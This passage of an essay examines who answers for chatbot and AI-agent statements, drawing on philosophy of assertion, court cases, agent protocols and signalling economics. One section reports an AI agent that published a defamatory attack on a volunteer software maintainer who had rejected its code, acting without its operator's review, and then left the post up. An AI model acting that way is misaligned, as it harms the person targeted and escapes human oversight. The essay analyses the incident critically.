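*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) applied this idea to machines nine years before ChatGPT. In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for a bag of wholewheat flour. He doesn't know what it will cost or which brands the shop sells, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy the flour, but if anyone asks why they bought wholewheat, Bart is the one who should answer. Nickel thinks a machine can likewise supply the words while a person or company takes responsibility for them. He thinks it absurd to hold a machine accountable for what it asserts, so if no person or company is responsible, nobody is.

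Nickel also explains how a machine without intentions could produce insincere speech. Suppose a coffee chain pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The directions are insincere because somebody designed them to mislead.

Ludwig says in *Proxy Assertion* that a human spokesperson can speak for a principal only if he has authorised her to do so and the audience understands the arrangement and knows whom he chose. Her words then commit him as if he had spoken himself, even if he is asleep or dead. For example, Richard Nixon's spokesman may have believed that a statement he made on Nixon's behalf was false, but the lie was Nixon's if the statement was false and Nixon knew it.

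Spokespeople also answer questions nobody foresaw. Ludwig thinks the principal is then committed to the gist of the answer but can disown details he never settled. The Trump administration, for example, could disown Sean Spicer's remark in 2017 that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons". A principal can also disown a statement that clearly contradicts what he told the spokesperson to convey. But if he knows what she said and keeps quiet, people will often assume he endorses it.

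This rule would be hard on the pump customer. Suppose the manufacturer told its bot to follow the manual, which gives a limit of sixty seconds, but the bot says two minutes. The manufacturer could disown that answer and any other that departed from its manuals. The customer can't see the bot's instructions, and the manufacturer may never find out what the bot told her, whereas journalists know roughly what a press secretary is there to say, and her employer soon hears about her slips. It would be fairer to hold the company to whatever the customer could reasonably assume the bot was permitted to say. Lawyers apply a similar idea, called apparent authority, to human employees.

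The company could still withdraw the answer, but unlike disowning it, withdrawing it means accepting that the company gave it.

### Scripts and interpreters

Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. No officer has to approve each notice, because the department implicitly endorses them all in advance. It holds that anyone caught speeding owes a fine, and the system applies that rule to particular drivers.

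One of Williams and Bayne's two objections to treating chatbots as proxies is that there is often no clear principal. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about her pump is not obviously talking to anybody's representative. The police department avoids this problem only because it has put the system to work on its behalf and endorses whatever the system produces, which is not the case in most chatbot conversations.

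Their other objection, which applies even to the police system, relies on Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script only conveys the principal's assertion. A press secretary who answers questions in her own words has to interpret her principal, so she makes her own assertions about what he believes, and people can stop believing her if she gets him wrong. A chatbot contributes too much to its answers to count as a script-reader. But if it is an interpreter, it must have understanding and beliefs and be open to sanctions, and the proxy account was supposed to work without those requirements.

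This is a good objection to calling the bot a spokesperson, but a weaker one to the claim that the company has committed itself. A supermarket that promises to honour whatever price its till scans is bound by the till's mistakes, even though the till neither reads a script nor interprets anyone. Nickel's account can use this point, because he holds that the machine can supply the content of a message while the company supplies its force.

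### Endorsing answers that nobody has read

The supermarket can keep its promise because it sets its own prices. If the till scans a £6 cheese at £4, the shop can make £4 the right price by charging it. A police department can decide to fine a driver, but that doesn't change how fast she was going. And the manufacturer can't make a seal last for two minutes by endorsing an answer that it will.

On matters of fact, a blanket endorsement commits you to more than you assert. Suppose I say, "Everything your doctor told you is right," without knowing what she told you. If she told you your tablets are safe with alcohol, and they aren't, what I said is false and you can blame me for saying it. But it would be odd to say I told you the tablets were safe, since I had never thought about them.

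One might reply that companies are different, because a group can assert something that none of its members believes. Ludwig imagines a chess club that will meet at the library if it is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A different third of the members denies each condition, so each passes by two votes to one. The club can then sincerely announce that the library meets all three, although every member thinks it fails one. Jennifer Lackey goes further in *Group Assertion*, arguing that a group can assert something even when no individual does.

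So the manufacturer might assert that the limit is two minutes even if none of its staff believes it. But the chess club's members considered each condition, whereas nobody at the manufacturer has considered this answer.

The company also has a good reason not to endorse every answer as true. Even a very accurate bot will get some of its next thousand answers wrong, so a company that knows this and still says they are all true is making a claim it has every reason to think is false.

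A company can sensibly accept responsibility for each of its chatbot's answers by promising to find out where the answer came from, correct it if it is wrong, and perhaps pay for any damage. This falls short of asserting each answer, but it would still give the customer much of what she wants from a speaker who stands behind a claim.

### The support bot and the general assistant

This undertaking is easier to attribute to the manufacturer than to the developer of a general assistant. The manufacturer has the test results, chose the subject and invited its customers to ask about it. A general assistant answers questions about pumps, Bolivian tax and the private lives of strangers, and nobody thinks its developer has a position on all of these.

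The same bot can speak for the manufacturer on some questions and not on others. If the customer asks the pump bot about a rash, she can hardly take its reply as the manufacturer's word on skin conditions. Ludwig says that a human spokesperson who strays from her job to joke with reporters is speaking in her own voice. If a chatbot has no voice of its own, its advice about the rash may have no speaker.

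Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxy accounts, which treat a chatbot as speaking for someone else, can't supply the commitment to a particular hearer that speech involves, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. If so, either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. His argument is persuasive for general assistants but seems too pessimistic about support bots. A manufacturer that sets up a bot to answer a customer's questions about her pump can owe her an explanation even if its staff have never heard of her.

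### The airline's chatbot

Courts have had to decide who answers for a chatbot's statements without a theory of assertion. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. On 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Hong and Foster, a chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying. It also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days later.

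Air Canada refused to pay because it did not allow applications after the flight. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. But the airline pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the right page.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the tribunal calling this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part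 of the site against another.

The tribunal found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It ruled that this was negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the tribunal's ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Still, the tribunal rejected an excuse that Nickel foresaw in 2013. He imagined a company whose ticket-selling system missed a price rise, and which then argued that the sales weren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. Under Ludwig's rule, Air Canada might have been able to disown an answer that contradicted its policy. The tribunal treated the answer as Air Canada's, which is better for customers who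 can't see the policy behind a chatbot.

However, Moffatt won because the airline had been careless. If it had taken reasonable care and the chatbot had still made the mistake, this claim would have failed, even though the statement would have been just as much Air Canada's. Like the supermarket with the faulty till, Air Canada could have made the chatbot's answer true by paying the refund.

### The radio host

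*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a general assistant. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Nobody had accused him of this, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

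The two sides disagreed about who had spoken. Walters's lawyers wrote in the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that OpenAI itself had published the accusation. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested that its outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". It also described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms of use that make users responsible for the output.

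Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, took a similar position when Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that the company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible for the chatbot's words. Holding the user responsible makes sense when an engineer has a model draft a manual and then signs it, but it makes little sense when someone asks a question because she doesn't know the answer.

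In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Under Georgia law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters had to show that readers could reasonably take the statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains why Walters failed. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read its warnings. He also knew the lawsuit was newer than the information available to the version he was using, and within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

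The judge gave two further reasons, either of which would have been enough. The first was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a system the company knew would make things up, but the judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he could not. The second reason was that he admitted he had suffered no loss.

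The judge in Walters v OpenAI did not have to decide whether OpenAI stands behind what ChatGPT tells people. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the accusation reached only one reader, who didn't believe it. She thinks a similar claim would be hard to win in England too, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. Who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement is still an open question there.

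A German court was more willing to treat a chatbot's words as its owner's. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court forbade xAI to spread the claim, holding that xAI had made the statement its own by letting it appear on Grok's account. This is close to blanket endorsement, but the court attributed the endorsement to xAI whether or not the company intended it. The order was only preliminary, and it concerned a public post, which anyone at xAI could have read and deleted, whereas a reply in a private conversation is harder to monitor.

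Other American suits involve more difficult facts than Walters's. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-generated search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, so it can argue that people believed the summary and that it lost money. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's statements about him, settled in August 2025, and sued Google that October. A settlement can compensate someone without establishing whose statement it was. Tedone wrote in July 2026 that clear trends across countries may take time to emerge.

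### "May make mistakes"

The wording of a disclaimer partly determines whether it cancels a chatbot's assertion. Admitting that the chatbot may make mistakes takes nothing back, because everyone makes mistakes. An author who writes in her preface that the book must contain some errors still asserts every sentence in it, and a reader who finds an error can complain. A company that writes "Do not rely on this without checking" goes further, because it is telling readers not to take the speaker's word. But a company will find it hard to say this convincingly in small print while advertising a product that answers questions.

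In Walters's case, the notices nearly cancelled the assertion. The judge cited them as one reason a reader like Riehl would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. She also treated them as part of OpenAI's effort to avoid harm, so they helped the company twice. But Riehl knew much more than what was in the notices. Goldman remarks that if notices like these can defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving them this much weight as trust in chatbots grows.

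A warning also informs only the person who reads it. The warnings would not have protected Walters's reputation if Riehl had ignored them and printed the accusation.

More modestly, a disclaimer can lower the standard a speaker has to meet. If a fitter says, "Off the top of my head, two minutes," he has still told you something, but you can't blame him as you could if he had claimed to have looked it up. This is probably the best way to understand the notice on a general assistant. But the notice doesn't help the reader much, because the same words appear beside the running limit of a rare pump and the capital of France. If the bot said it couldn't find the manual for this pump, she would know which answer to check.

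Terms of use may also limit a company's liability (what it has to pay), where the law allows it, but they don't change its answerability. For example, an airline can cap its compensation for lost luggage and still have to tell you where your bag was last recorded.

The link in Moffatt's conversation worked rather like a disclaimer, since it led to the correct policy, but the tribunal still held Air Canada liable. This seems right, because the airline knew its own policy, just as the manufacturer has its own test results, and neither has much excuse for leaving customers to find the correct answer elsewhere. The developer of a general assistant has a better excuse when the question is about another company's pump.

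### Damages and a company's word

Suppose the customer relied on the support bot, ran her pump dry, and the seal burned out after ninety seconds. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. If a court applied the same test to the manufacturer, the customer would struggle most to prove negligence. The manufacturer was careless if it could have given the bot the manual but let it answer without it. If it had connected the bot to the manual and tested it on a thousand questions, it may not have been careless, and might owe her nothing on this ground.

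Even then, the company told her something false about its own product. She can fairly ask where the two-minute figure came from and expect the company to correct the answer. The woman who asked a general assistant has a weaker claim on its developer, which never presented itself as an authority on her pump and probably told her to check the assistant's answers.

Suppose the manufacturer pays for a new seal and says nothing else. The customer has her money back, but she still doesn't know how long the new seal can run dry, which was her original question.

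Another customer may have received the same answer but not yet run her pump dry. She has lost nothing, so she has no claim for damages. But if the manufacturer had given her its word, it would owe her a correction before she relied on the figure. To send one, it would need a record of what its chatbot had told people, and someone with access to the test results who was responsible for dealing with mistakes. If the company arranges this in advance and tells its customers that it has, they have something close to its word, even though nobody at the company read the chatbot's answer before it was sent.

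## What happens when AI agents report to people and to each other?

A customer who distrusts a support bot at least knows which company to complain to. When an AI agent published an attack on a man in February 2026, he had no such company to turn to because nobody had said whose agent it was.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how an account called crabby-rathbun offered matplotlib a small change to make it faster, in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account seemed to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended through accounts of its own. Shambaugh turned the change down, and the agent replied with a link to a blog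 post about him. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* dates the incident to 11 February and records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

In his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. He had written up this particular task so that beginners could learn from it, which took him longer than making the change would have. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. In the third post, he places the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the account was active at regular intervals, day and night. The agent published an apology during the same stretch but left the attack online.

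The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator calls the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog about the work. When it reported someone's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it, and responded to news of the criticism with "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that it remains unclear why the operator let the agent run for six more days.

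Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted without direction, 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person wrote it and pretended to be an agent. The speed and style of the posts favour the first possibility. But the main evidence about what the operator did is the operator's own statement, which is also anonymous. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to prove it by posting a code on one of its accounts. The operator did publish the statement on the agent's blog, which shows that the writer controlled the blog but not what instructions the writer had given the week before.

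### Who made the accusation?

On the assurance view, unless somebody had given readers their word, the post didn't give them the special reason for belief that testimony provides. If the statement is true, the operator hadn't read the accusation, so they hadn't vouched for it. If Sparrow and Flenady are right about machines, the agent couldn't vouch for it. The name on the blog didn't show who, if anyone, had. One of Shambaugh's readers traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who died in 1943.

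A company can assert something by proxy through a spokesperson, but Ludwig requires the audience to know whom the spokesperson speaks for. This audience didn't know whom the agent spoke for, so the operator doesn't meet that condition, even though "Respond how you want" is a broad authorisation. The operator's position changed once the agent passed on the complaints. Someone who learns of a false notice on her noticeboard and leaves it there is answerable for its staying up, even though she didn't write it. However, the operator was anonymous and therefore hard to question.

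A reliabilist would judge the post by the process that produced it. The agent's configuration file instructed it to "have strong opinions", to stop hedging and not to back down if it was right. Shambaugh reports that the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors, and the agent was writing about the man who had just rejected its code. Readers had no good reason to think that this process produced true claims about people. They could check parts of the post against the public discussion on GitHub, but then they were relying on that discussion rather than on the post.

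Butlin and Viebahn's version of the norm-of-assertion account gives a similar result. People could keep track of MJ Rathbun's credibility, and the apology suggests that the agent was sensitive to criticism. It is much less clear that losing credibility was bad for the agent. Shambaugh calls it "ephemeral, editable" and endlessly copyable, so a new copy could start again under another name. If nothing was at stake for the agent, it did not assert the accusation in Butlin and Viebahn's sense. Cappelen and Dever, who count chatbots as full speakers, would say that the agent did assert it.

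The agent also posted a comment about responsibility, arguing that a human subordinate can be retrained or dismissed, but an operator can do little to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". In fact, the operator could have switched the agent off or deleted the post. The argument better supports the view that the agent can't be held responsible, since neither step would have made it answer for anything.

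Shambaugh wants rules that let people trace an agent to an operator who is liable for it, much as an owner can be liable for a dog's bite. He compares his case with Ars Technica's publication of invented quotations, where readers knew whom to blame and the site withdrew the article. Such rules would give the victim someone to sue, but if the operator really did not read the post, there would still be nobody who could explain why it contained those particular accusations.

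### What does it mean for one program to tell another something?

The readers of the Rathbun post were people, but in the last of the four pump cases, the supplier's agent sends the two-minute figure to the buyer's agent, and perhaps no person sees it until a technician follows the maintenance schedule. Computer scientists had to decide what a message from one agent to another means decades before agents ran on language models.

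One early answer was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, from the 1990s. Each KQML message has a label for the kind of act it is, such as asking or telling. In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, Labrou and Finin define "tell" by the states of the two programs. Program A may tell program B something only if A believes it and knows that B is interested in the question (formally, that B wants to know whether B believes it too). "Believes" here means only that the claim is true, or provable, in A's own stored data.

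A standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents built a successor, FIPA-ACL. Its definition of "inform", in FIPA (2002), has a precondition and an intended effect. If sender *i* informs receiver *j* that φ, then

precondition: B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)

intended effect: B*ⱼ*φ

The precondition for an "inform" message is that the sender believes the proposition φ and does not think the receiver already has a view on it, even an uncertain one. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ. A receiver that gets the message may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes φ depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

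The standard therefore assumes that senders are sincere. According to a footnote, an agent might sometimes prefer to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information. Such cases are outside the standard's scope, which is a large exclusion for agents that buy and sell things.

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can check whether a sender meets a definition like this. The buyer's agent can read the message about the pump, but it can't look inside the supplier's software for a belief. Singh adds in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that, given the theories of belief then available, even someone who knew exactly how a program was built couldn't determine what it believed. So if the figure was wrong, nobody could tell whether the sender had broken the rule.

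Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. A person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever she meant by it. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee, who makes something a foul by saying "foul", while a player who says the same word changes nothing. On Singh's account, when *x* informs *y* that *p*, the sender takes on three commitments:

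1. to *y*, that *p* is true;
2. to *y*, that *x* believes *p*;
3. to the group in which they are dealing, that *x* has reason to know *p*.

Singh adapted these commitments from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who says something claims that it is true, that they are sincere and that they are justified in saying it. Singh's second commitment still mentions belief, but the receiver doesn't have to verify that belief for the message to count as informing. The receiver can also challenge a sender that contradicts itself a moment later.

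This dispute largely repeats the one about human assertion. FIPA's definition resembles Grice's, since it relies on what the sender believes and intends the receiver to believe. Singh's resembles Brandom's, in which speakers keep track of what they have committed themselves to. Singh's practical objection is a little weaker now, because researchers can find states inside a language model that track truth, at least for simple statements. But they need access to the model's internals, which a buyer doesn't have for its supplier's model.

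Singh's account also has a gap, because he makes the agent the debtor and a commitment is worth little unless someone can be held to it. He allows agents to break commitments, subject to further commitments that can prescribe what they must do instead. If an agent broke those too, the others could exclude it. Like a register of approved models, exclusion would protect them without necessarily punishing the agent.

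The gap closes if the debtor is the firm behind the agent. A supplier and a buyer could agree by contract that the supplier is committed to whatever its agent says about its own pumps. Neither firm would then need to know whether a language model has beliefs. They would have to list the subjects the agreement covers, because a pump bot's advice about a rash, for example, doesn't commit the manufacturer.

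### What current protocols record

Agents built on language models have mostly dropped the old labels. *G2CP* (2026) observes that they typically write to each other in ordinary language. Two protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) are especially prominent. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects them to each other.

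Both protocols fix the form of a message and leave the models to interpret it. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) says that MCP's designers did this to keep the protocol simple. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a well-formed flight-booking request that doesn't ensure both agents understand "New York" the same way. "Run dry" could cause the same problem, because one agent might take it to mean no liquid at all and another a low flow.

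In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity, skills, address and login method. A message has a role, either "user" or "agent", and one or more parts, such as text or a file. In one example, a client asks about the weather and gets back the text "Today will be sunny with a high of 75°F" in a task marked as completed, which means only that the agent has finished. The reply includes identification numbers for the task and the report, but not the source of the forecast.

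The protocol lets agents cite sources but does not require it. Another example in the specification shows an optional extension that attaches a source's title, authors, web address and relevant passage to a claim about global temperatures. The designers also intended agents to work together without revealing their internal plans or tools, so a buyer's agent could not apply FIPA's test of belief.

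As *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains, A2A also lets an organisation sign its Agent Card. The organisation's software first puts the card into a standard form, so that two copies with the same content are identical character for character. It then signs that text with a private key, which only the organisation should have. A client puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the content has changed since signing. This guards against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker.

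According to Ghumare, the signature shows that the card is intact, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, which documents one software kit for building agents, both signing and checking are optional. Many organisations haven't yet reached the stage of signing their cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 that published an Agent Card in August 2026, but a client following the standard could read the cards of only ten. *LDP* (2026), which proposes a protocol that records more about the models behind agents, describes the security features of A2A and MCP as only partial.

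A signed card does not show that any later message is true. If the supplier also signed every message its agent sent, the buyer would find out if somebody changed "two minutes" to "three minutes" on the way. The buyer could also prove later that the message had come from someone with the supplier's key. But if the agent had invented the two minutes, the software would still have signed the message, because it does not check the figure against the test report.

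An engineer who signs a manual is supposed to have checked something first, even if she didn't, but there is no such expectation when a program signs thousands of messages an hour. The program's signature is more like the company logo above a support bot's answer, though it is very hard to forge. If the supplier has agreed to be bound by its agent's messages, the signature can establish that the statement is the supplier's. To show that a person had checked the figure, that person would have to sign a statement saying so, with a key the agent couldn't use, and even then the buyer would have only that person's word for it.

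### Three relays and three reporters

Messages between agents often pass through several hands. Suppose that the supplier's test report gives the right limit, one agent summarises the report, a second copies the summary into a catalogue, and a third reads the catalogue and writes the maintenance schedule. If each of them preserves the truth 95% of the time, and no later mistake happens to undo an earlier one, the chance that the schedule is right is

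0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or about 86%.

After ten such relays, the figure would be about 60%. For it to stay at 95% after three relays, each relay would have to be right about 98.3% of the time. Any doubt about the original test report lowers the figure further. If the report had a 90% chance of being right, then after three relays the schedule would have roughly a 77% chance of being right for the right reason.

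An agent that forwards the original sentence along with its own summary avoids most of this loss, because the next agent can check the original. This helps most when the claim depends on a condition that a summary might drop. For example, shortening "two minutes in cold water" to "two minutes" keeps the number but makes the claim false for anyone pumping hot water.

Agreement among several agents can make up for their individual unreliability, but only if they are independent. Suppose three agents, each right 90% of the time, all say yes when asked whether the pump can safely run dry for two minutes. If they reached their answers independently, the chance of three yeses is 0.9³ = 0.729 when the true answer is yes and 0.1³ = 0.001 when it is no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are now 729 to 1.

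If all three agents copied their answer from one source that is right 90% of the time, the chance of three yeses is 0.9 when the correct answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no. The odds are then 9 to 1, the same as for a single agent's answer. The buyer's agent receives the same three messages whether the answers were copied or independent.

Even a small suspicion of copying matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three agents shared one source and a 90% chance that they were independent. The odds become

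(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.729) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.7461 / 0.0109, or about 68 to 1.

That is still strong evidence, but less than a tenth as strong as 729 to 1. Improving each agent's accuracy from 90% to 95% while copying is still suspected would raise the odds only to about 170 to 1, so a buyer would gain more by ruling out copying.

Sharing one source of information can reduce misunderstandings between agents but also spread errors. *G2CP* describes a system in which all the agents use one graph, a database of things and the connections between them, which its builders clean up once at the start. This makes two agents much less likely to mean different pumps by the same name. But if the graph gives the wrong running limit for a pump, every agent that looks it up will confirm the wrong limit.

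### Do agents catch each other's errors?

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested how errors spread in teams of language models by making some agents faulty. When one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, the team's performance fell by 5.5%. In the other two arrangements, it fell by 10.5% and 23.7%. Letting agents challenge each other's messages and adding an inspector to review them let the teams recover from up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

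Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). By their measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately without checking each other's results, but only 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated the work. On tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Passing the pump figure from test report to schedule is a task of that sort.

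An AI agent that checks another agent's work is useful only if it will disagree. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield had models of different abilities debate their answers, and found that accuracy could fall as a debate went on, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the others' answers. Someone who saw only the final round would have found the agents in agreement and might have taken this as confirmation.

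Models can also make the same mistakes without communicating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That rate would badly weaken the second opinion about a rare pump. In that example, each model was right 60% of the time, and an answer they agreed on was right about 96% of the time, because they gave the same wrong figure in only one in ten of their joint errors. If they did so in six in ten, an answer they agreed on would be right only about 79% of the time (0.36 / 0.456).

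Newer models make fewer errors than the ones in these experiments, so the effect sizes have probably changed. But Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Better models may therefore be wrong less often without becoming more useful as checks on each other. Reading the test report is a better way to check a pump's running limit than asking another model.

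### Whom should the technician ask?

Suppose the technician who follows the buyer's schedule burns out a seal after ninety seconds and wants to know where the two-minute figure came from. She needs to trace it back to a person, and agents can prevent that even when they all follow the rules.

KQML provided for this kind of break. Labrou and Finin describe a broker, a program that finds another program able to answer a question and forwards the reply. The asker is supposed to understand that the broker doesn't necessarily believe the answer. But the forwarded message omits the name of the program that answered, so the asker knows that some program believes the claim but not which one. The source doesn't know that the asker has its answer, so it couldn't send a correction.

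There can be good reasons to withhold a source's name, as journalists often do, but the newspaper's editor still answers for the story. Similarly, an agent's principal could withhold its supplier's name from a customer if the principal agreed to answer questions about the supplier's claims itself. The technician can't use a message that hides its source if the sender also disclaims the content.

For her to know whom to ask, the message about the pump would have to carry:

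1. the claim in its original wording, with its conditions, such as "in cold water";
2. the document or test it came from, or a note that a model generated it without one;
3. a label showing whether the sender is asserting the claim, reporting someone else's or guessing;
4. the agents that handled it, and any changes they made;
5. the person who checked it, if anyone did, and what she checked it against;
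6. the firm that answers for it, with a contact who can look up this particular message.

Current protocols could record most of this information. The citation extension in A2A's example has room for the source, an Agent Card can identify the organisation behind the agent, and tasks have numbers that a log could refer to. The logs are a weak point because, as Ghumare notes, a single request may pass through several layers of software, each of which keeps its own records. An agent could also invent a checker's name as easily as a figure, so the checker's own signature would be worth having for item 5.

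The message should also include a way to send questions back. A2A already lets an agent that needs a person's approval pause the task and pass the request up through each agent that delegated the work. Firms could handle the technician's question similarly, with each agent passing it along the chain to a person. If the nearest agent answers it instead, she will probably get a fluent explanation of the two minutes from a program that has never seen the test report.

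With the six items, she could ring the supplier, quote the test number and learn that the test used cold water, while her pump moves hot water. The supplier could then send a correction to every agent listed as having passed the claim on. The contact in item 6 should be a job title rather than a named engineer, because the pump may well still be running after the engineer has left.

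## What happens to trust when readers cannot tell whether anyone answers for a text?

The technician can trace the two minutes back to a test only if the firms kept the right records. Most readers have just a text and a name at the bottom. A name under two clear pages about pump seals used to mean that the signer had probably spent an afternoon thinking about the subject, but a language model can now write those pages in seconds.

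### Why cheap text hurts honest signers

Economists would call the signed pages a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can't see how able a worker is, but they can see something that able workers find easier to produce. The signal is informative as long as less able workers would lose more than they gained by imitating it.

Suppose that signed reports are right 98% of the time if the signer checked them and 80% of the time if not, and that readers can't tell which is which. When 90% of the reports are checked ones, the chance that a random signed report is right is

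0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962, or 96.2%.

Then text becomes cheap, more people sign reports they haven't checked, and the checked share falls to 40%. The chance is now

0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.872, or 87.2%.

The checked reports are as reliable as before, but a reader's risk of being misled has risen from 3.8% to 12.8%. If she needs 95% confidence before she acts, a signature is no longer enough, and she has to verify every report, including those the signers have already checked. Until she does, she can place only 87.2% confidence in an honest signer's report, even though it deserves 98%.

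*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models what economists call pooling, in which the weaker sender uses AI to match the quality that the stronger one reaches by hand, and the receiver treats both as average. Honest people may also work harder to stand out. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, describe a market in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. In one version of the model, employers can still tell the workers apart, but workers who buy AI output raise the standard that the ablest must meet. Unless AI is very cheap, the ablest then work harder than they did before it existed.

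There is field evidence that the signal has weakened. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailoring showed effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

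Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market with written signals removed. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures assume that employers can learn nothing from written applications, so they are closer to a worst case than to a measurement of today's market.

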